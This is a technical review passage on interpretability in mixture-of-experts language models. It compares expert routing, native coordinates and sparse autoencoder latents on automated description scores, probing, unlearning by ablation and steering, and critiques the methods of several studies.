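A specificity of 0 means that the unit's own description did no better than the borrowed one, and 1 means that it fitted perfectly. For MoWE's coordinates, $r$ was 0.601 and $q$ was 0.162, which gives

$$\frac{0.601 - 0.162}{1 - 0.162} = \frac{0.439}{0.838} \approx 0.52$$

Each row of the results covers 100 units from each of the 19 layers, or 1,900 in all.

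| Units | Raw purity | Shuffled floor | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoWE, latents | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |
| MoWE, coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| Dense, latents | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| MoWE, rotated coordinates | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| Dense, coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dense, rotated coordinates | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE, rotated coordinates | 0.633 | 0.484 | 0.289 |
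| Standard MoE, coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |

Standard MoE had the highest raw purity of the three sets of native coordinates but the lowest specificity. Its descriptions fitted well because they were broad. Half of the models' training text was source code, and code made up 56.2% of the strongest passages for standard MoE coordinates, compared with 38.7% for MoWE coordinates. A description such as "program code" fits many such coordinates, so the borrowed descriptions scored 0.495.

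This suggests that the high raw purity came from the mixture of text. In an earlier experiment with smaller models trained only on scientific documents, standard MoE had a raw purity of just 0.262, compared with 0.427 for a dense model, and a floor of 0.086. Its specificity was lower than the dense model's in both experiments.

Raw purity ranges only from 0.567 to 0.633 in the table, while the floor ranges from 0.143 to 0.495, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how well borrowed descriptions fit. That is sensible to measure, but it also penalises redundancy. If two coordinates in a layer both respond to Java, an accurate description of either one will also fit the other, and both will get a low specificity.

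Rotating the coordinates made no difference in the dense model and no significant difference in standard MoE, but it reduced MoWE's specificity from 0.523 to 0.384. This fits the designs, since only MoWE ties each expert to one axis.

### What the test shows about latents

Mankash and colleagues emphasise that MoWE's coordinates are about as readable as the dense model's latents. The difference of 0.035 favours MoWE, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.070. These units come from different models, however, and someone analysing a particular model has to choose between the units available for that model. In both models where they tested latents, the latents had higher specificity, by 0.114 in the dense model and by 0.032 in MoWE, where the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.062. A developer who trained MoWE could reasonably decide that a gain of 0.032 isn't worth the trouble of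 training an autoencoder.

The autoencoders could probably have been better. Each was trained on about 12 million vectors, and on average 52% of the latents in the dense model and 70% in MoWE were dead, though auxiliary losses can now prevent most dead latents. Mankash and colleagues scored only live latents, as is usual. These still outnumbered the coordinates several times over, but a per-unit average does not reflect that.

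The score also depends on the type of autoencoder. In a supplementary test on the dense model's residual stream, TopK latents scored 0.506 and rotated coordinates, which are arbitrary directions, scored 0.417. Latents from an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty scored only 0.332. A researcher who had tested only the autoencoder with a sparsity penalty might have concluded that latents are useless.

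MoWE's own autoencoder is an unusual case because it keeps 38 latents and a MoWE update has at most 38 non-zero entries. It could reconstruct the update perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for positive values and another for negative ones, which would use 1,536 of its 12,288 latents. The trained autoencoder left 0.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the dense model's, so it may have partly rediscovered the coordinates.

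The test favours coordinates over latents in two ways. First, a coordinate can be positive or negative, but the test uses only the tokens on which its value is highest. It would therefore miss one of the two features that Elhage and colleagues' smallest network stored in a single number. Latents are never negative, so they don't have this problem. Second, the top 40 passages cover a larger share of what a latent does than of what a coordinate does, because an average live latent in the dense model's dictionary is active on about 0.65% of tokens, while an average MoWE coordinate receives a value on about 5%.

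The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. In a 10-layer pilot by Mankash and colleagues, the dense model's latents had higher raw purity than MoWE's coordinates (0.419 against 0.376). As a baseline, they subtracted the score of each model's rotated coordinates, which was 0.264 for the dense model and 0.119 for MoWE. This put MoWE ahead, 0.257 to 0.155.

The table has no row for the latents of the standard MoE model because Mankash and colleagues didn't train an autoencoder on it. The standard design is the one in common use, so their test doesn't show how latents and native units compare in the models most people would want to analyse.

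### A task with known causes

Mankash and colleagues also ran an experiment that needs no language model as a judge, because the right answers are known. Each example starts from one of 32 hidden causes, which makes certain bits likely to be on in a 256-bit input and a 128-bit target. The model receives only the input and must infer the cause to predict the target. The residual stream has 128 coordinates, and each MoE layer has 32 experts, of which 4 run. In MoWE, each expert writes to its own group of four coordinates. The researchers divided the other models' coordinates into the same groups of four, though the groups have no special role in those models.

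They measured how strongly each coordinate correlates with each cause and scaled the 32 correlations, ignoring their signs, to sum to one. The largest share is the coordinate's purity. The effective number of causes is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big)$$

where $p_c$ is the share of cause $c$. If four causes have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the purity is 0.6 and the effective number is about 3.

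Both the individual coordinates and the groups of four had higher purity and fewer effective causes in MoWE than in the dense and standard MoE models. Setting one group to zero also harmed predictions for a narrower set of causes in MoWE than in standard MoE. MoWE was no less accurate than the other models on this task.

In both routed models, the choice of experts identified the cause quite well, carrying about 2.97 nats of information about it in standard MoE and 3.01 in MoWE, out of a possible $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$. The standard model's router therefore separated the causes, and the mixing happened when the experts wrote to shared coordinates. Mankash and colleagues zeroed groups of coordinates in the standard model. Switching off whole experts instead might have had effects as selective as MoWE's.

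A related experiment tested how the strength of the load-balancing penalty affects routing in MoWE models trained to reconstruct inputs from 16 clusters. Without the penalty, the model used nearly the same two experts for every cluster, so the routing carried almost no information about the cluster. With a very small penalty, the routing carried 1.56 nats. Increasing the penalty 500-fold reduced this to 0.31 nats and spread each cluster over about 12 of the 16 experts. This supports Lasy and colleagues' argument that strong load balancing makes experts less specialised, at least in a small model on synthetic data.

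### Unreadable coordinates and readable experts

Mankash and colleagues found that a standard MoE model's coordinates are no easier to describe than random directions, while Herbst and colleagues found that most whole experts in such models can be described in a sentence. Both findings can be true because each coordinate of a standard MoE layer adds together contributions from different experts.

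Suppose a layer has three experts, each with one subject, and its output has two coordinates. The Java expert writes (3, 3), the geometry expert writes (3, −1) and the music expert writes (−1, 3). The first coordinate is high on Java and geometry, and the second is high on Java and music. A judge who read the strongest passages for either coordinate would find two unrelated subjects, even though each expert has only one. A researcher can still recover the subject from the router's choice of expert, which can't be determined from a high value on one coordinate.

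The findings also come from different models and different tests. An expert in Mankash and colleagues' standard MoE model has 8 neurons, compared with 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Herbst and colleagues' test had no shuffled floor. None of these studies applied the same test to the whole experts, neurons and latents of one ordinary MoE layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B would be a good model for such a test, because Zhuo and colleagues have already trained dictionaries on the outputs of three of its MoE layers. Researchers would need one definition of activity for all three kinds of unit, such as the length of the vector the unit adds to the output.

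### Probing the neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues argue for whole experts partly on evidence that the neurons inside them are less polysemantic than the neurons of dense models. They tested six MoE and six dense models on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 concepts related to LaTeX, 20 related to code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. They used k-sparse probing, which tests how few neurons are enough to detect a concept. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, trained a classifier on those neurons with 75% of the tokens, and tested it on the rest. They tried seven values of $k$ from 1 to 64.

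If a single neuron detects a concept as well as 64 neurons do, the concept has its own neuron. In the MoE models, one neuron often did nearly as well as 64, while the dense models usually needed more. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than models with sparser routing. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

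Herbst and colleagues compared MoE models with dense models and didn't probe any latents, so their results can't show whether expert neurons are better units than latents.

The method also seems to favour MoE models. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues trained probes on each layer of a dense model and on each expert in each layer of an MoE model, then reported the best score. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, and it gets higher with more attempts. The dense OLMo-1B gets 16 attempts per concept, Mixtral 256, OLMoE $16 \times 64 = 1{,}024$ and Qwen3-30B-A3B 6,144, so the models with sparser routing also tend to get more attempts.

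A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the tokens, so the test set for one of its probes has about 156 tokens, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. Suppose every probe in both models would score 0.80 on unlimited data. If we treat the score as a simple proportion, its random error is about 0.032 for an expert and 0.011 for a dense layer. The best of 1,024 independent scores is typically about 3.2 standard errors above the average, and the best of 16 is about 1.8 above. The best score would then be about 0.90 for the MoE model and 0.82 for the dense model, although their neurons are equally good. Real probes are neither independent nor equally good, so this is only an illustration. But Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, with no third set for choosing the best expert.

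They also scored each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, and they describe balancing the positive and negative examples before this step, not after it. If an expert receives 600 positive tokens for a concept and 30 negative ones, a classifier that always answers yes has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.98. That score reflects the router's choice alone. Positives that went to other experts also don't count as misses. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems in their chess test by scoring neurons on every token and counting a neuron as inactive when its expert didn't run.

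Even a fair score near 1 would not show that a neuron is monosemantic, because the probes only test whether it separates the concept from its surroundings. The negative examples for a LaTeX concept come from scientific papers, so a neuron that responds to both superscripts and Korean text would pass.

The conclusion may still be right, since it agrees with the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues and, more weakly, with the chess results for the Switch Transformer. Herbst and colleagues could check how much the selection matters by repeating the whole search with shuffled concept labels. The best score from that search would be a floor for the real scores, much like the one from shuffled descriptions.

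### How far to trust the scores

A unit can have a high automated score even if the model has learned nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and found that the latents scored about as well as those from trained transformers. A random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so a latent can pick out one word or a group of words. A description such as "the word Monday" is then easy to verify. A good score shows that a unit's activity is easy to describe, but this may be due to the text rather than anything the model learned. The chess test separates trained from random models much better, as Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders trained on a random model scored close to zero on board reconstruction.

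Labels for the experts in an untrained model might also predict their activity fairly well, because an untrained router would tend to send a given word to the same experts. Herbst and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Mankash and colleagues report no automated scores for untrained MoE models, so it isn't clear how much of an expert's score reflects training.

Arbitrary directions in a trained model also score well. When tested alongside the autoencoders, rotated coordinates of the dense model had a specificity of 0.390, about 80% of the latents' 0.489. The latents' score therefore looks much less impressive than it would if arbitrary directions scored zero.

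The results also depend on how researchers set up the test. van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one choice at a time. They varied the body of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

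$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance of one latent's score across conditions is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good. Values near zero mean that a latent's score under one condition says almost nothing about its score under another, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. For Apertus-8B, the results were:

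| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw of passages | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Wording of the description | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

The low values in the first row may be partly legitimate, because a latent for medical terms should behave differently on computer code. The second row is more worrying, because drawing different passages from the same text reshuffled the ranking of latents almost completely. For three of the four scores, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Someone who picks the most readable latents or experts from one run of such a test may get a different list on the next run.

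Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. The type accounted for at most 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the body of text accounted for 50%. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference between two types was moderate on simulation and almost absent on fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers can't safely use these scores to compare autoencoders across papers. The same must apply to comparing experts from one paper with latents from another.

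Average scores are steadier than the scores of single latents. Across four bodies of text, the average detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, though average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Mankash and colleagues' results include a similar small check, because they scored rotated coordinates once alongside the native coordinates and once alongside the latents. The rotated coordinates' specificities were 0.375 and 0.390 for the dense model, and 0.384 and 0.388 for MoWE.

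Repeating the measurement moved the averages by at most 0.015. MoWE's lead of 0.255 over standard MoE, which appeared in 18 of 19 layers, is far too large to be explained by which passages were sampled. The gap of 0.035 between MoWE's coordinates and the dense model's latents is only about twice that variation. Both gaps were measured on one checkpoint per design and one mixture of science and code, so the confidence intervals cover variation between layers and units but not between training runs or bodies of text.

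## Changing behaviour through experts and through latents

A unit's automated score doesn't show how changing the unit would affect the model. The model may have other ways to reach the same answer, so switching off a well-described unit may change little. The description may also omit some of the unit's weaker uses, and switching the unit off removes those too.

Researchers test a unit's effects with three operations. Switching a unit off, also called ablation, subtracts its contribution from the layer's output. For expert $j$ and latent $i$, this gives

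$$y' = y - g_j E_j(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y' = y - f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's column in the decoder matrix. Adding a unit's value elsewhere, or steering, inserts a multiple of its direction where the model didn't produce it, for example on a different prompt. Tracing measures one unit's effect on a later one. The researcher switches off unit $a$, runs the rest of the model and records how far the activation of unit $b$ falls. Herbst and colleagues' trigger-and-target test does none of these, because it estimates an expert's effect from a single unaltered run.

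### Removing a subject from Monet

Park and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of whole subjects from the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Monet. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and grouped its 57 subjects into 14 fields such as biology and law. They assigned an expert to a field if the router's weight for that field was at least twice its weight for any other. On average, this assigned about 2.2% of the experts to each field. They then switched off all of one field's experts and repeated the exam in all 14 fields.

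When Park and colleagues switched off the model's biology experts, its accuracy in biology fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, while its accuracy in the other fields fell by 0.4 points on average. Switching off the chemistry experts lowered accuracy in chemistry by 5.5 points, the largest loss for any field. Switching off the law experts lowered accuracy in law by only 0.8 points, although there were 47,179 of them and only 30,155 chemistry experts. A strong router preference for using certain experts in a field therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the model needs them to answer questions about that field.

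The losses are small partly because Monet's accuracy was not far above guessing to begin with. Guessing gives 25%, and Monet averaged about 35% over the 14 fields, so the average loss of 2.7 points is roughly a quarter of its margin over guessing. Chemistry fell from only 29.6% to 24.1%, which is no better than guessing. Mathematics started at 25.3%, so its fall to 22.2% can't show that any knowledge disappeared. Engineering lost 4.1 points, which is only six of its 145 questions.

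Park and colleagues call this unlearning, but the weights stay in the model, where other experts still use them. Anyone who has the weights could switch the experts back on.

### The same removal in three other models

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models, but they had to choose the units differently each time. No expert in OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, met the two-to-one rule, so they removed the most activated expert for each field. In a dense Llama-type model about the size of Monet, they suppressed about 6% of the neurons for an average field. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they suppressed latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries with 262,000 entries, about as many as Monet has experts per layer.

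The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the 14 removals.

| Model and unit | Target field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, assembled experts | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE, whole experts | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense model, neurons | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, latents | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Removal is by far the most selective in Monet, where the loss on the target is about 15 times the loss elsewhere. The ratio is about two in OLMoE and in the dense model.

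Most of the accuracy loss in the last row comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The other fields lose nearly as much as the target, but this doesn't show that latents are useless for removal. When Park and colleagues inserted the autoencoder into Gemma without suppressing any latents, accuracy was already 3.9 points lower. Suppressing the latents had very little further effect, lowering accuracy by only about 0.3 points in the target field and 0.05 in the others. In 5 of the 14 fields, accuracy on the target rose slightly.

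The OLMoE row may also understate what ordinary experts can do. The most activated expert for biology probably runs often on everything, so we'd expect its removal to hurt other fields. Park and colleagues could have ranked the experts by how strongly each one favours biology and removed those at the top, even though none favoured it by two to one. Still, the lack of such an expert fits Lasy and colleagues' finding that OLMoE's experts each cover several unrelated topics.

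### Programming languages and toxic text

Park and colleagues got much larger effects with programming languages. They trained a Monet model on source code, chose experts by the same two-to-one rule, and measured the share of programming problems that the model solved in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Experts switched off | Solved before | Solved after | Average change in the other five |
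|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| Java | 81,945 | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 |

Removing experts nearly eliminates the model's ability in Python, Lua or PHP and has little effect on its ability in other languages. This is the best evidence that researchers can use experts to remove one ability and leave related ones mostly intact. But the method isn't reliable for every language. The model kept most of its JavaScript ability after losing 11% of all its experts.

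In one printed example, the altered model was asked to complete a Python function that checks whether two numbers in a list are close together, and it wrote a shell script that starts a web server. In another, it continued a Python function with a C-style main program. The model may still have been able to solve the problems and lost only the ability to continue in Python, but we can't tell from the scores.

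To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues ran the model on toxic prompts, correlated each expert's router weight with the toxicity of the text, and switched off every expert whose correlation exceeded a threshold. They then sampled 25 continuations for each of 1,200 difficult prompts. With every expert on, 92.6% of the toxic prompts in this set produced at least one toxic continuation. Switching off 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 76.8% without changing the average score on eight general benchmarks. Switching off 14.4% reduced it to 56.4% and lowered the benchmark average from 47.8% to 46.7%. Among the eight, the score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fell further, from 52.9% to 49.4%.

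The rule also selects experts that aren't toxic. One of the published examples responds to "idiot" but also to "idolatrous". Another responds to words for diseases, mostly in passages about preventing or treating them, and its correlation of 0.34 is high enough for removal at every threshold tested. Park and colleagues don't report what happens when the same number of randomly chosen experts is removed, so some of the fall in toxicity could come from disrupting the model in general.

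### Tracing a prediction in MoWE

Mankash and colleagues used all three operations on MoWE's output coordinates. They had GPT-5.6 Luna label nearly all of the model's 14,592 coordinates before choosing any examples, so they couldn't adjust the labels to suit the result.

The researchers studied the prompt "A right angle is 90", which the model continues with "degrees" with probability 0.715. At the last token, 38 coordinates are active in each of 19 layers, 722 in all. They set each one to zero in turn and recorded how the later coordinates and the score of "degrees" changed. They used these effects and the labels to pick a path of four coordinates.

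| Layer | Coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 402 | Numeric literals |
| 7 | 424 | Measurement numbers |
| 8 | 757 | Quantity and measurement |
| 13 | 274 | Measurements and distances |

Each coordinate supports the next, and the last supports "degrees". All four are active on prompts about straight angles, acute angles and circles, but weak or inactive on prompts about the number of sides of a shape.

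Setting all four to zero lowered the logit of "degrees" (its score before the softmax) by 1.79. As a control, Mankash and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random sets of four active coordinates from the same layers, and 95% of these lowered the logit by less than 0.15. With the original four set to zero, the model still predicted "degrees", and the probability fell only from 0.715 to 0.670.

These figures are consistent only if the logits of competing tokens fell too, because a softmax depends on the differences between logits. The odds of "degrees" started at $0.715/0.285 \approx 2.5$. If its logit alone had fallen by 1.79, the odds would have been divided by $e^{1.79} \approx 6$ and the probability would have dropped to about 0.30. The actual odds fell only to about 2.0. The logits of the competing tokens must therefore have fallen by about 1.6 as a group, so only about 0.2 of the drop was specific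 to "degrees". The path has a large effect on the model's output, but most of that effect isn't a preference for "degrees" over other words. Comparing "degrees" with its main rivals, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters, would have been more informative.

The control for the single links is also weak. Mankash and colleagues report that every link is stronger than at least 95% of the alternatives from the same layer. But they chose the links by their measured effects, and about two of 38 active coordinates will always be in the top 5%. The control for the whole group is more convincing because 1.79 is about twelve times the 95th percentile, though the same selection affects it.

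### Moving the coordinates to another prompt

The model continues "A rectangle has four" with "sides" (probability 0.226) and ranks "degrees" 166th. Mankash and colleagues took the seven largest positive coordinate values from the angle prompt, multiplied them by 1.5 and added them at the last token of the rectangle prompt, which made "degrees" the top prediction. None of 500 random sets of coordinates in the same layers had this effect when given the same values.

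The random controls show that the choice of coordinates matters. However, "degrees" ranked first with a probability of only 0.098, while "sides" fell to 0.007. Nearly 90% of the probability went to other words, so the edit suppressed the correct answer much better than it produced the intended one. Mankash and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the prompts, the coordinates and the strength while building the example, and that their $p$-values don't correct for this.

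In a second case study, a detector and seven fixed coordinate values made MoWE begin a refusal on 99 of 100 requests about explosives and on 9 of 100 harmless requests. However, the test covered only the next token.

### Steering with latents

To steer with a latent, a researcher adds its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model writes,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

where $m_i$ is usually the latent's highest recorded activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether this works. A language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one zero makes the whole score zero. A text that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question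 gets nothing.

Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, and that writing the request into the prompt worked best. In the same year, Dana Arad and colleagues replied that latents steer well if researchers choose them by their effect on the model's output. A latent that detects a concept in the input often does little to make the model express it.

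Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether latents that are easier to interpret are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on the residual streams of three dense models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. They gave each autoencoder an automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score.

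Autoencoders with more readable latents tended to steer better, but the two were only weakly correlated (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.30). In a random pair of these autoencoders, the more readable one steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and was absent or slightly negative among those with more than 500 active latents. Each level of sparsity had only 15 autoencoders, so the correlations at each level are uncertain.

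Wang and colleagues then tried to choose latents better by amplifying each one and measuring how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. They kept the latents that caused large changes in either direction, and these had an average steering score at least double that of unselected latents.

| Choice of latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
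| Arad and colleagues' method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Part of the gain may come from trying several groups of latents for each autoencoder and keeping the one that steered best. The scores are still low on a scale up to 2, and the comparison doesn't include prompting.

Wang and colleagues also claim that the link between readability and usefulness vanishes for the latents that steer best. Their evidence is a correlation of about −0.07 between an autoencoder's readability and its percentage gain from selection. But percentage gain depends on the starting score as well as the final one. If selection raises one autoencoder from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200% and the second 100%, but the second still steers better. The result shows that readability doesn't predict the percentage gain from selection,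 but more readable latents may still steer better after selection.

### Editing around the reconstruction error

There are two ways to apply an edit to latents, and they treat the reconstruction error differently. Suppose a researcher changes the latents from $f$ to $f'$. One option is to replace the layer's output with the edited reconstruction, and the other is to add only the change to the original output:

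$$y' = W_{\text{dec}} f' + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad y' = y + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$$

If the researcher changes nothing, so that $f' = f$, the replacement still gives the imperfect reconstruction $\hat{y}$, while the addition gives $y$ exactly. The loss of 3.9 points in Gemma before any suppression shows that Park and colleagues used the replacement. The addition would have avoided this loss and made the comparison with Monet fairer. The usual steering formula also adds a change to the model's own vector, so it doesn't have this problem.

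Adding only the change, however, leaves the reconstruction error in the model, including anything about the target concept that the dictionary missed. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a quarter of the variance is in the error. Switching off every latent about Java there would leave whatever that quarter contains about Java. Feature absorption causes a similar problem. Switching off the latent for words starting with "S" would do nothing to "short", because the latent is already inactive on that word. Both problems could help explain why suppressing latents had so little effect on Gemma's exam results.

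Switching off an expert avoids these difficulties, because a researcher can subtract its exact output and leave the other experts' outputs in that layer unchanged, as long as the router doesn't select a replacement.

### Side effects of each kind of edit

Switching off an expert removes everything it does. If a researcher switched off expert 72 in layer 30 of Qwen3 to stop the model from helping with an algorithm, this would also remove what the expert contributes on exercise and health. Removing an average expert in that model also affects more than 600 times as many tokens as removing an average latent in Zhuo and colleagues' dictionaries, though the expert's contribution to many of them is small.

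Blocking an expert before the router chooses can have a further side effect, because the ninth-ranked expert then runs in its place. With the average router weights at layer 30, blocking the top expert would leave the other seven with a total weight of 0.769, and the replacement would add at most about 0.074. After rescaling, each of the seven would count for roughly 19% more. Subtracting the expert's output after routing avoids this, but it makes the layer's whole update smaller or larger than it normally is.

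An edit to a latent is narrower, but it moves the activations along a direction that other features may share. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a researcher adds 10 units of the first. If a later layer detects the second feature by taking a dot product with its direction, that dot product will rise by 6, although nothing about the second feature has changed. Most pairs of latents overlap less than this, but a large dictionary has many pairs, and steering often uses values near or above the latent's normal maximum. This interference may be one reason strong steering makes text less fluent.

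Both kinds of edit can also fail to remove a concept that the model stores in several places. An edit to one layer doesn't affect what other layers add to the residual stream. Editing four coordinates across four layers did not stop MoWE from predicting "degrees".

### What a fair comparison would need

To test which unit gives better control, researchers would have to use the same model, layer and target for both. They would choose the experts and latents from the same texts, with the same rule, and measure the results on different texts. They would subtract latents from the original output so that reconstruction error didn't count against the latents, and include random units of matching size as a control.

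The edits would also have to be equally strong. Switching off more units usually lowers performance further both on the target and elsewhere, so OLMoE's loss of 4.9 points on the target and 2.2 elsewhere can't be compared directly with Monet's 2.7 and 0.2. Researchers could switch off units in stages and compare the damage elsewhere when both methods have lowered performance on the target by the same amount. They should also test simpler methods, such as an instruction in the prompt, since AxBench found these hard to beat.

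Qwen3-30B-A3B would again be a suitable model, because expert 50 in layer 30 mostly drives latents about Java, and Zhuo and colleagues' dictionary contains those latents. A researcher could switch off the expert in one run and subtract its Java latents in another, then measure how well the model writes Java, other programming languages and ordinary prose. Switching off the expert would probably damage both Java and unrelated text more than subtracting the latents would, but the size of the difference is hard to guess.

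Park and colleagues came closest to such a test, but each kind of unit they compared belonged to a different model, with its own training data and its own rule for choosing units. Wang and colleagues studied only dense models, which have no experts. Mankash and colleagues had most of what the test requires, since they had both MoWE's coordinates and an autoencoder trained on the same vectors in the same model, but they ran their case studies only on the coordinates.
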